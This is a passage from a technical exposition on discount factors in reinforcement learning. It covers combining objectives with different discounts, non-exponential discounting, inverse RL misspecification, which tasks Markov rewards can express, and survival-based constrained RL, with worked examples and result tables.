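Pitis proves that the problem is general. If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no method of combining objectives meets all of the following conditions. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combination must be too, a condition called Pareto indifference. The method must also work for any set of individual preferences, and each objective must make some difference to the result.

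The proof starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. Consider two plans that both begin with the same action. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans after that action, as measured by each objective. We can discount each objective first and then combine them, or combine them first and then apply a common discount γ. The two results must agree:

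w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

We can choose the plans so that they have equal value under the first objective but not under the second. Then D₁ = 0, and the equation gives γ₂ = γ. Plans with equal value under only the second objective give γ₁ = γ. The two discounts must therefore be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the method works for any preferences.

Pareto indifference is a weak requirement. It even allows the combination to give an objective negative weight, which Pitis wants in case one of the people is a sociopath. Dynamic consistency is a stronger requirement, but without it the agent can end up playing forever. A designer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by imposing one discount on everybody, but the household robot would then serve preferences that at least one of its owners doesn't have. Pitis leaves open whether such an "objective" time preference exists.

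### Letting the weights decay

Pitis's own remedy is to let the weights change with history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount. After one day the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work, as in the second row of the table, and the agent goes to work as planned. The reward for play now depends on how many days have passed, so it is no longer Markov in the original state. Adding one number per objective to the state, a running product like the one that fixed the cliff example, makes the reward Markov again and takes much less memory than storing the whole history.

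The theorem doesn't determine the combined discount. If it is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.003 after ten days. If it is 1, the weight on work falls to 0.35 and the weight on play to 0.001 over the same period. Both choices give the same ranking of plans from the same history, because that ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights. They can give different rankings when the agent compares prospects that follow different histories. Pitis regards the choice as a normative question and doesn't answer it.

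A larger worry is that the first day's preferences now govern all later days. This is the aim when a single agent has a bad habit, but in a system that serves people over decades, later users would live with the priorities of the first ones. Ranking policies by their value averaged over the states they visit would treat all days alike. However, the top-ranked policy would be to work every day, even though playing on just the first day would make that day's agent better off and leave the later ones no worse off.

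Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which each objective's factor y becomes a moving average of the old plan and the present preferences:

y ← η × y × (objective's discount/combined discount) + (1−η) × present weight

With η = 1, the agent keeps the first day's plan forever, and with η = 0, it plans afresh every day. In a test, the agent's preference changed over the first ten days from playing now to playing one day in every ten.

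| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays 5 days, then 1 day in 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays 3 days, then 1 day in 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays 1 day, works 14, then plays 1 day in 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays 1 day, works 50, then plays 1 day in 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays 1 day, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98 the first day's agent loses almost nothing, because it gives very little weight to what happens after 50 days. The agent still adapts to its new preferences eventually, but it is no longer strictly dynamically consistent. The designer again has to choose how fast old preferences should fade.

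### When plans stay consistent

Combining different discount factors leads to discounting that isn't exponential. Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 want the same reward, and a robot gives them equal weight. A delay of one, two or three steps then multiplies the reward by 0.70, 0.53 or 0.43. The first step of delay reduces the remaining value by 30%, the second by 24% and the third by 19%. The percentage lost per step also falls under hyperbolic discounting, which behavioural research suggests describes people better than a constant discount factor does.

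Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has 30. Going home is worth 0 and ends the episode. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t). Before buying, the whole sequence is worth

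−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so buying and exercising beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

The best policy is no longer obvious, and Skalse and Abate define three candidates. A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made at the start, so it buys a membership and exercises. A naïve agent replans at each step and wrongly assumes that it will follow the new plan, so it buys a membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy one. By the agent's initial preferences, the three outcomes are worth 1, −1 and 0. With a constant discount, all three definitions give the same policies.

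Among discount functions of delay, only exponential ones never cause such reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate credit to Strotz (1955) and to Lattimore and Hutter (2014). The choice between a reward at delay t and a larger one at delay t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), where d(t) is the weight at delay t. As time passes, both delays shrink by the same amount, so the choice can stay the same for all rewards only if the ratio is the same at every delay. Hyperbolic weights fail this condition because their ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

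A transition-dependent discount can vary and still be consistent, because it belongs to a transition and doesn't restart with each new plan. The discount accumulated so far multiplies all the agent's remaining options equally. If the designer's observations include a clock, the theorem of Bowling and colleagues can represent a resolute hyperbolic agent, though they don't address hyperbolic discounting. In the gym example, the discount is 1/2 on buying and 2/3 on exercising. The plan is worth −1 + ½(−16 + ⅔ × 30) = 1, as before. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4, so the agent exercises.

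A resolute agent needs the clock because it may have to act differently in the same state at different times. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, the discounted values are 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it arrives after two steps, they are 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits. Naïve and sophisticated agents restart their discounting at each step, so in episodes of limited length they always have suitable policies that ignore the clock.

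### Inferring a reward with the wrong discount

When nobody can answer questions about lotteries, a designer can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually by assuming that a person is more likely to take actions with higher discounted value. Behaviour contains less information than preferences over histories do. Adding a shaping term γψ(s') − ψ(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish the two rewards. If the algorithm uses the person's γ, this ambiguity is harmless because both rewards rank all policies in the same order. But a shaping term defined with one discount can change the ranking when policies are evaluated with another.

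Suppose a person moves freely between two rooms and gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the right-hand room. The person's discount is 0.99, but the algorithm assumes 0.98. The algorithm could return either the original reward or that reward plus a shaping term with γ = 0.98, where ψ is 200 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left.

| Move | Simple reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
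| Left to right | 1 | 197 |
| Stay right | 1 | −3 |
| Right to left | 0 | −200 |

Under the simple reward, going right is always worth exactly 1 more than going left, whatever the discount. At γ = 0.98 the same is true of the shaped reward, so it fits the person's behaviour perfectly. If a designer then trains a robot on the shaped reward with the correct discount of 0.99, starting on the left, moving right and staying there is worth 197 − 3 × 99 = −100, while staying left is worth 0. The robot therefore avoids the room that the person likes. A smaller error in the discount can have the same effect if ψ is larger, for example if the algorithm assumed 0.989 and ψ were 2,000.

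Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an algorithm must have exactly the right discount to guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they show that a nearly correct discount doesn't guarantee even a similar ordering of policies, contrary to their earlier expectation. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for identical policy orderings, to 1. However close an incorrect discount is to the correct one, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, although on their scale it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*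 (2024) reaches the same conclusion at greater length.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward that fits the data rules out a guarantee. In the two-room example, an algorithm that favours simple rewards would probably return the right reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is still among them. For instance, if only one transition has a reward, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But the discount is hard to get right, since published estimates of how people discount vary widely. An error about how randomly a person chooses is harmless in the same framework, though.

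Assuming the wrong form of discount can be just as misleading. A naïve person buys a gym membership in order to exercise, but then goes home instead. If going home is worth 0, an algorithm that assumes a constant discount and perfect choices must infer that the membership has a reward of at least 0, when the true reward is −1.

Telling the algorithm how the person really discounts removes this error but not the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that a hyperbolic agent's behaviour determines the reward only up to a different kind of shaping, one suited to how the agent plans. Suppose a designer uses the inferred reward to train an agent with a constant discount γ. In almost any environment with episodes of limited length, some other reward explains the person's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies at γ. This holds unless γ equals the person's discount over the first step,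 which is 0.5 for the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3. Even then, the two ways of discounting differ from the second step on, which makes the inferred reward unreliable in some environments.

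## Which tasks a free choice of discount adds

If a designer only wants certain policies to be optimal, a free choice of discount adds no tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, characterise the sets of policies that a Markov reward can make optimal, and these sets are the same for every γ between 0 and 1. The discount affects which tasks can be specified when the designer also cares how the other policies rank.

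### Permitted actions

The reward of 0 and −1 that makes one chosen policy optimal can also make sets of policies optimal. Suppose the designer lists one or more permitted actions for each state, and sets the reward to 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Then, for any γ, only the policies that always choose permitted actions have value 0, the highest possible, from every state.

Under any other reward, too, the optimal policies are all the combinations of best actions, one for each state. This is because all optimal policies have the same values, so which actions are best in a state doesn't depend on which optimal policy the agent follows elsewhere. The same is true with transition-dependent discounts below 1, so they can't make any further sets of policies optimal.

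The same reward also works under Abel and colleagues' start-state test, but there a forbidden action counts only in states the policy can reach.

Some sets of policies don't have this form. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always go in the same direction. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north in some places and east in others. They also point out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. For that policy to be optimal, all three moves must be equally good, so always playing rock is optimal too.

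Changing γ with the reward fixed gives the designer much less control than changing the reward with γ fixed. In the corridor, adjusting only γ can make the coin optimal, or the walk, or both at the threshold, but never the door. Adjusting only the reward can produce any of these outcomes, and can also make the door optimal.

Like the reward for Pitis's optimizing MDP, the 0 and −1 reward requires the designer to know the right actions already.

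Such a reward also describes actions instead of results, which matters if the environment changes. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions, which can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red and a green button. The agent starts in one of the rooms at random. In the first environment, red keeps the agent where it is and green moves it to the other room. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The task is to press red in the left room and green in the right room. An agent that does this ends up staying in the left room in the first environment and in the right room in the second.

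If the reward can depend only on the room, it must be higher in the left room in one environment and in the right room in the other. A reward of this kind can easily express the task in either environment, but no single one expresses it in both. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer ones. In this example, rewarding the button presses would work in both environments. But if the designer really wanted the agent in the left room, that reward would send it to the wrong room once someone swapped the buttons.

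Skalse and Abate raise a related difficulty with the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A Markov reward can express this in any one environment, but the designer first has to work out which states the agent can get back to the start from.

### When the order of two actions matters

When the designer wants a whole ordering, the discount can make a difference, as a small invented example shows.

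A hospital robot has time for two actions. It can mop a floor (x), wipe a window (y), deliver a hot meal (z) or collect an empty tray (w). There is only one state, and every action leads back to it. The designer has three requirements:

- xy and yx are equally good
- xx is better than yy
- zw is better than wz

With a constant discount, the value of xy is R(x) + γR(y) and the value of yx is R(y) + γR(x). The difference between them is

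(1−γ)[R(x) − R(y)]

The second requirement means R(x) > R(y), so the difference can be zero only if γ = 1. But the difference between zw and wz is (1−γ)[R(z) − R(w)], which is also zero when γ = 1, so no constant discount meets all three requirements, whatever the rewards.

A discount that depends on the action adds tasks. For example, let γ be 1 after actions x and y and 0.9 after actions z and w, with a reward of 1 for x and z and 0 for y and w.

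| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 1 + 1 × 0 | 1 |
| yx | 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |
| xx | 1 + 1 × 1 | 2 |
| yy | 0 + 1 × 0 | 0 |
| zw | 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 1 |
| wz | 0 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |

The discount after collecting a tray applies to whatever the robot does next, not only to delivering meals. With these numbers, mopping before collecting a tray is also better than mopping afterwards, which the designer may not have intended.

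These plans are trajectories rather than policies, because a policy that depends only on the state would have to repeat the same action. To turn them into policies, we can add a state for the second step, so that a policy specifies one action for each step. The reward for an action can then differ between steps. For example, the designer can make a late meal worth less than an early one. With this added state, a constant discount can meet all three requirements.

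A constant discount still can't reproduce the whole ordering. In the table's version, xx has value 2 and zx has value 1.9, so mopping is the better first action if the robot mops next. But xy and zy both have value 1, so the two first actions are equally good if it wipes a window next. With a constant discount, the value of a policy is the reward for the first action plus γ times the reward for the second. Replacing x with z in the first step therefore changes the value by the same amount whatever comes next, so if xx is better than zx, xy must also be better than zy.

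A transition-dependent discount avoids this because the first action can change how much the second one matters. Alternatively, the state can record the robot's first action, like the extra information that fixed the cliff example.

### Risk aversion as a discount

A varying discount can also express a common form of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate consider a choice between a policy that reliably earns 5 and one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but many designers would prefer the certain 5. Economists often model this preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the total grows, such as

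U = 1 − e^(−αG)

where G is the total and α is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk.

Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5, we can't get the same effect by writing a second Markov reward whose return equals U. If two rewards with the same γ rank all trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and U doesn't have this form. Their theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment rules out. They note that any transformation of the return is possible in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state.

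But suppose the original rewards are undiscounted and the discount in the new task can vary. If the agent receives a reward r and then a further total of G, its utility is

1 − e^(−α(r+G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)(1 − e^(−αG))

The right-hand side is a new reward, 1 − e^(−αr), plus the utility of what comes later, discounted by e^(−αr). The risk-averse task therefore has a Markov reward, with a discount that depends on how much the agent has just earned. With α = 0.1, the certain 5 has utility 0.39 and the gamble has 0.33, so the agent chooses the 5. After earning it, the agent multiplies the utility of everything later by 0.61.

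The Markov reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows that the designer's preferences over histories determine this discount, so no constant could replace it if the rewards vary in size. However, the original rewards can't be negative, because a negative reward would make the discount exceed 1.

The exponential function works because past earnings don't change which gambles the agent accepts. They only reduce how much its later choices matter. An agent with logarithmic utility takes larger risks as it gets richer, so its past earnings change how it ranks future options. No positive discount can reproduce that change in ranking unless the state also includes the agent's earnings.

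### The exclusive-or task

Abel and colleagues give a small task with the same difficulty. It has two states and two actions, A and B, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Let AB be the policy that takes A in the first state and B in the second. The acceptable policies are AB and BA, and the unacceptable ones are AA and BB. This is the pattern of exclusive-or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

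Suppose the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does. Let p be the total discounted weight of its visits to the first state and q the total for the second. These weights are the same for every policy, so

V(AB) = pR₁(A) + qR₂(B)

V(BA) = pR₁(B) + qR₂(A)

V(AB) + V(BA) equals V(AA) + V(BB). If AB and BA were both better than AA and BB, the first sum would be larger, so the task can't be expressed. Changing γ changes only p and q, and the two sums stay equal. Abel and colleagues conclude that no choice of reward and constant discount can express the task. Choosing the reward and the transition probabilities, with γ fixed, doesn't help either.

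A transition-dependent discount makes the weight of the second state depend on the first action, so the sums need no longer be equal. To see why it still fails, consider an agent that takes one action in each state and then stops. If Γ(a) is the discount after the first action, the value of taking a and then b is

R₁(a) + Γ(a)R₂(b)

AB is better than AA only if Γ(A)[R₂(B) − R₂(A)] is positive, and BA is better than BB only if Γ(B)[R₂(A) − R₂(B)] is positive. If both discounts are positive, these conditions contradict each other, because the first requires R₂(B) > R₂(A) and the second requires R₂(A) > R₂(B). A discount of 0 doesn't help, because the second action then has no effect on the return.

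The hospital robot's first action could change how strongly it should prefer one second action to another. In the exclusive-or task, the first action has to reverse that preference, which would require a negative discount, as in Pitis's example of work and play.

Letting the agent alternate forever doesn't help. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in a single state can produce one that is at least as good everywhere. If AB is optimal, BA must be too, because changing BA's action in one state gives AA or BB, which are supposed to be worse. But then both actions are best in both states, so AA and BB are also optimal.

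As with the cliff, the designer can solve the problem by adding memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* does this with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant events and selects the reward function to use at each step. In the exclusive-or task, the automaton stores the previous action and selects a reward function that rewards the agent for taking the other one.

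The paper also gives a solution without memory, which ranks policies by the absolute value of their expected return. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. It receives −1 for choosing A in the first state or B in the second, and +1 for the other two choices. AB and BA have expected returns of −1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), while AA and BB both have 0. AB and BA, the two acceptable policies, therefore tie for first place in absolute value. The rewards and the discount are ordinary, but the objective is no longer the expected return.

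### Testing whether a reward exists

For larger tasks, a designer needs a systematic way to find out whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues provide one based on linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints. For each policy, they calculate how often the agent is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

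For a given policy, let ρ(s,a) be the probability of taking action a in state s at step t, multiplied by γ^t and summed over all steps t. The policy's start-state value is the sum of R(s,a)ρ(s,a) over all states and actions. With γ fixed, ρ is known for each policy, so every statement about which policy is better is a linear constraint on the unknown rewards.

Suppose the designer wants the optimal policies to be exactly those in an acceptable set. The program requires all the acceptable policies to have the same value and every unacceptable policy it checks to be worse by at least ε. It then finds rewards that maximize ε. If the maximum is positive, these rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

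In the exclusive-or task, the constraints are V(AB) = V(BA), V(AB) ≥ V(AA) + ε and V(AB) ≥ V(BB) + ε. Since V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB), adding the two inequalities gives ε ≤ 0, so the program correctly reports that no suitable reward exists.

The program only has to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of one-state changes that never make it worse. That series must pass through a policy the program has checked, so the original policy can't be better than the checked one. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. Two acceptable policies therefore require at most 16 comparisons instead of 79.

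Abel and colleagues give similar programs for orderings of policies and of trajectories. The researchers also combine the constraints from several environments to look for one reward that works in all of them. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but a complete ordering may have to list an enormous number of policies. The method requires that rewards can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

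A designer who is free to choose the discount has to repeat the test at different values of γ, because the visit totals ρ are not linear in γ. The same program works with transition-dependent discounts if the designer fixes them in advance and weights each visit by the product of the discounts before it.

### How many random tasks a reward can express

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They generated small environments and random sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, each environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied six properties, including γ.

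In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward was clearly larger when acceptable policies only had to have higher value than the unacceptable ones and could differ in value from each other. The share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became less alike. Policies that differ in many states can be combined in many ways, and every combination would have to be acceptable too. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they used.

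In the stricter version, where all acceptable policies must be optimal, γ should make no difference. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for others works at every γ between 0 and 1, so a set of acceptable policies that is expressible at one of these values is expressible at all of them, provided the reward can depend on the action. This argument doesn't cover the looser version, where the sizes of the visit totals may also matter.

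A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward produced by the program. The environment was the small grid with a goal and a fire that Abel and colleagues use to motivate orderings. The agent's moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves at right angles to the intended route and relied on a slip to make progress.

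With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy that differed slightly from both, on average over 50 runs. The usual reward makes different policies optimal, so Abel and colleagues don't interpret this difference as a failure of that reward. They also expected the designed reward to teach the agent quickly, because so much knowledge of the desired policy went into it.

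### Discounted reward, average reward and other formalisms

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. For discounted reward, the designer may choose the Markov reward and any constant γ in [0, 1). Even with this freedom, discounted reward and average reward can each express an ordering that the other can't.

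Rewards collected in finite time don't affect the average reward, so it can't be used to rank one route above another if both lead to the same final state, where the agent stays forever. With a discount, a reward of 1 at the start of the preferred route is enough to rank it higher.

Suppose an environment has two states, and an agent can stay in the first or leave it for good. The designer wants the policy of never leaving to rank first, and all policies that leave with a fixed positive probability at each step to tie, however small that probability is. Discounted reward cannot express this ranking, but average reward can if the agent receives 1 for each step that begins in the first state and 0 for every other step. An agent that never leaves then averages 1, while any other agent eventually leaves and has a long-run average of 0.

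With a constant discount, a tiny change in α, the probability of leaving at each step, changes the value only slightly. Under the same reward at γ = 0.99, never leaving is worth 100, and a policy with α = 0.001 is worth about 91. For every reward and every γ below 1, the values of the policies that might leave approach the value of never leaving as α approaches 0. So if those policies all had the same value, never leaving would have that value too.

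The argument doesn't apply at γ = 1. If leaving gives a reward of −1 and every other transition gives 0, never leaving is worth 0, and every other policy is worth −1 because under it the agent is certain to leave eventually. A transition-dependent discount of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving gives the same values. White's formalism allows these discounts, so it can express this ordering of policies, which no constant γ below 1 can express.

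The table compares five formalisms on four orderings. Linear temporal logic, one of the 17, expresses a goal as a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory, such as "the agent never leaves". It ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true.

| Ordering | Constant γ below 1 | Average reward | Reward machine | Temporal logic | Transition-dependent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
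| One route better than another to the same final state | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Never leaving first, all other policies tied | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Three repeated actions, ranked strictly | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Exclusive-or | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Temporal logic fails on the third ordering because each of the three policies produces a single trajectory, and a formula can only divide trajectories into two groups. Average reward fails on exclusive-or for the same reason as a constant discount, since the averages for AB and BA have the same sum as those for AA and BB. The 17 formalisms don't include transition-dependent discounts, which the paper leaves to future work. The last column follows from the examples above, with discounts limited to between 0 and 1.

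The overview *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates some of these results. It lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward with a discount. This is true of the second ordering in the table, but only the discounted version can express the first.

They also restate the 2021 result informally, saying that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem is only that such environments exist. The stronger version fails in an environment with a single state, where a reward of 0 for the acceptable actions and −1 for the others expresses any set the designer chooses.

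## Constraints enforced by shortening the future

A designer can also use the discount factor to discourage unwanted behaviour. Suppose a walking robot should keep its joint torques below a limit. The designer can lower the discount factor on any step where the robot exceeds the limit, so that all later rewards count for less, instead of subtracting a penalty. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) build a general method on this idea, which resembles White's soft termination, in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

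At each step the environment reports a violation c(s,a), which is 0 if the agent respects every limit and grows as it exceeds them. The method converts the violation into a factor

α(s,a) = e^(−λc(s,a))

where λ sets how strongly violations count. The factor multiplies both the current reward and the discount, so the learning target for a state becomes

αr + γαV(s')

The simulator keeps running after a violation, and the agent keeps learning from what happens next. If we interpret the discount as a survival probability, the expected return is the same as if each violation ended the episode with probability 1−α, before the agent received that step's reward.

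With γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and a violation of 0.5, α is about 0.61. A continuation value of 100 then adds 60 to the target instead of 99. An agent that commits the same violation at every step has an effective horizon of about 2.5 steps instead of 100.

### When the future is bad

A continuation value of −100 adds −99 to the target if the agent respects the limit and −60 if it breaks it, so the agent gains 39 by breaking it. The target equals α(r + γV(s')), and a smaller α always moves it towards 0, which hurts the agent when r + γV(s') is positive and helps it when negative. White's taxi exploited the same effect when it kept circling the pickup point.

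Milosevic and colleagues exclude this case in their theory by assuming that rewards are never negative. They acknowledge that some rewards in their experiments on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark are negative, so they add η = 0.1 to every reward during training. At γ = 0.99 this raises a value by at most 10, so a continuation value of −100 becomes −90 at best, and the violation still gains the agent 35. Returns in the benchmark can be low enough for this to matter. WCSAC, one of the comparison algorithms, ended with an average return of −2,301 on the Ant task, and a bonus of 0.1 per step would take about 23,000 steps to offset that.

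Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ranking of policies, as it does in any task that can end. Milosevic and colleagues explain this change through a constraint on survival. The agent must survive, with at least some chosen probability, until a random stopping time that equals t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The standard way to enforce this constraint is to add the survival probability, multiplied by a weight η, to the objective. This is equivalent to adding η to every reward, so η is a bonus for survival.

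In the walking experiments, the reward is 1 minus muscular effort, which lies between 0 and 1. The constant 1 already acts as a survival bonus, so η is set to 0. If the reward had been minus effort, the robot could have reduced its losses by breaking every limit.

### Two versions of what follows a violation

The paper's two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, use the same discounted rewards. Both also penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, which helps keep learning stable, but they count this penalty differently after a violation.

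AS-SAC, which builds on SAC, treats a constraint violation as a possible move to an absorbing state, where the agent makes no more decisions. Later penalties therefore shrink along with later rewards. VT-MPO builds on MPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. VT-MPO uses "virtual termination", in which rewards may stop but the agent continues to act, so later penalties keep their ordinary weight γᵗ.

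In ordinary SAC, the reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, which subtracts a constant from the reward at each step. Programmers can safely drop this constant. AS-SAC subtracts it only while the agent survives, so dropping it changes the task. Milosevic and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that continues with a reward of 0.4 and one that ends the episode with a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9 and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy's probability of continuing is 0.71 with the constant and 0.98 without it.

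The penalty can also make a policy's value negative even when all rewards are positive, which could encourage violations during training. The best policy's value can't be negative, because the agent could always follow the reference policy and incur no penalty.

### Walking within limits

The main test used three humanoids, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, in the Hyfydy simulator. The agent had to minimise effort while keeping its speed between about 1.09 and 1.32 metres per second and the force on each foot below 1.3 times body weight. Other limits covered joint torques and the share of muscles active at once. λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million training steps.

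The table compares VT-MPO with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), which adjusts the weight on effort in the reward during training. It shows how closely each gait matched recordings of people, averaged over three runs at each method's best point in training.

| Humanoid | VT-MPO | EWA | Best point, VT-MPO | Best point, EWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% | 4 million steps | 20 million steps |
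| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% | 31 million steps | 41 million steps |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% | 21 million steps | 90 million steps |

The gaits are about equally realistic, and VT-MPO trained more steadily. It also reached its best gait match earlier, but this is weaker evidence that it learns faster, because neither method trains on the gait match, so the match can peak at any time. The limits came from an extensive search for the settings that gave the most human-like gait, so the method replaces tuning reward weights with tuning limits, though the limits are at least in physical units, such as newton-metres.

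The researchers also trained the 22-muscle humanoid on survival alone, ignoring effort. Its survival probability was 0.68, compared with 0.69 with the normal reward, so the constant 1 in the reward already gave the agent enough incentive to stay within the limits.

### Fixed penalties and cost limits

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for a violation wherever it happens, whereas α removes a fraction of the value the agent could still gain. Suppose an agent can break a limit early in a task for an immediate reward of 20, with a continuation value of 100, or late in the task for an immediate reward of 4, with a continuation value of 5. Respecting the limit gives no immediate reward.

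With a fixed penalty of 10, the agent breaks the limit early, when doing so gains 20, and respects it late, when doing so gains only 4. With α = 0.61, it does the opposite. Breaking the limit early is worth 0.61 × (20 + 99) = 72, less than the 99 for respecting it. Breaking it late is worth 0.61 × (4 + 4.95) = 5.4, slightly more than the 4.95 for respecting it.

The standard formulation of constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a budget for the expected total violation, with later violations discounted. Many algorithms then raise or lower a penalty until the policy stays within the budget. This suits quantities such as fuel, where only the total matters. Survival depends on the expectation of e^(−λG), where G is the total violation so far, and e^(−λG) hardly changes once G is large. Suppose λ = 1 and one policy has a 10% chance of a violation of 5 on the first step, while another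 has a 10% chance of a violation of 1,000. Both have a survival probability of about 0.90, but their expected total violations are 0.5 and 100. Milosevic and colleagues use this construction to prove that a survival requirement can't limit the expected total violation in general.

A discount factor that depends only on the current state and action also can't track how much of a budget the agent has used. If the budget is 1, an action that uses 1 is acceptable only if the agent has used none of it so far. The designer would have to add the amount used to the state.

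The two requirements agree in the special case where the total violation up to the random stopping time follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is τ, the survival probability is 1/(1+λτ), so a limit on either the mean or the survival probability implies a limit on the other. Among unconstrained agents on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, the measured totals were closest to an exponential distribution in Ant and HalfCheetah, two running tasks with a speed limit. In CarButton, a navigation task, the fit implies that only about a fifth of the totals were above zero, so the formula doesn't apply.

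### How λ trades reward against violations

The next table gives average rewards on four of these tasks after a million steps, with the cost per episode in brackets. The benchmark allows a cost of up to 25. MPO has no constraint, MPO-PID adjusts a penalty automatically, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits expected cost at each update.

| Task | MPO | MPO-PID | CPO | VT-MPO | AS-SAC |
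|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 (254) | 543 (33.7) | 1,522 (20.0) | 829 (1.3) | 2,779 (0.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 8,654 (979) | 2,498 (47.9) | 1,163 (18.2) | 2,021 (1.6) | 2,608 (0.2) |
| PointPush | 6.3 (36.3) | 2.4 (30.0) | 0.4 (18.3) | 1.8 (13.4) | −0.3 (80.7) |
| CarButton | 26.0 (250) | 0.5 (61.8) | −0.8 (41.0) | 15.5 (303) | 0.1 (311) |

On the running tasks, AS-SAC had the highest return of the methods that met the cost limit, although it used almost none of the cost allowed. CPO learns only from fresh experience, which puts it at a disadvantage when training is short. With ten times as much training, the best algorithm in SafePO, a library of constrained methods, reached returns of 3,297 on Ant and 3,337 on HalfCheetah.

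In these runs λ rose to 0.9. The researchers also trained AS-SAC with fixed values of λ.

| λ | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | CarButton reward | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,797 | 975 | 11.3 | 232 |
| 0.05 | 2,918 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 2,868 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2,817 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 2,766 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 137 |

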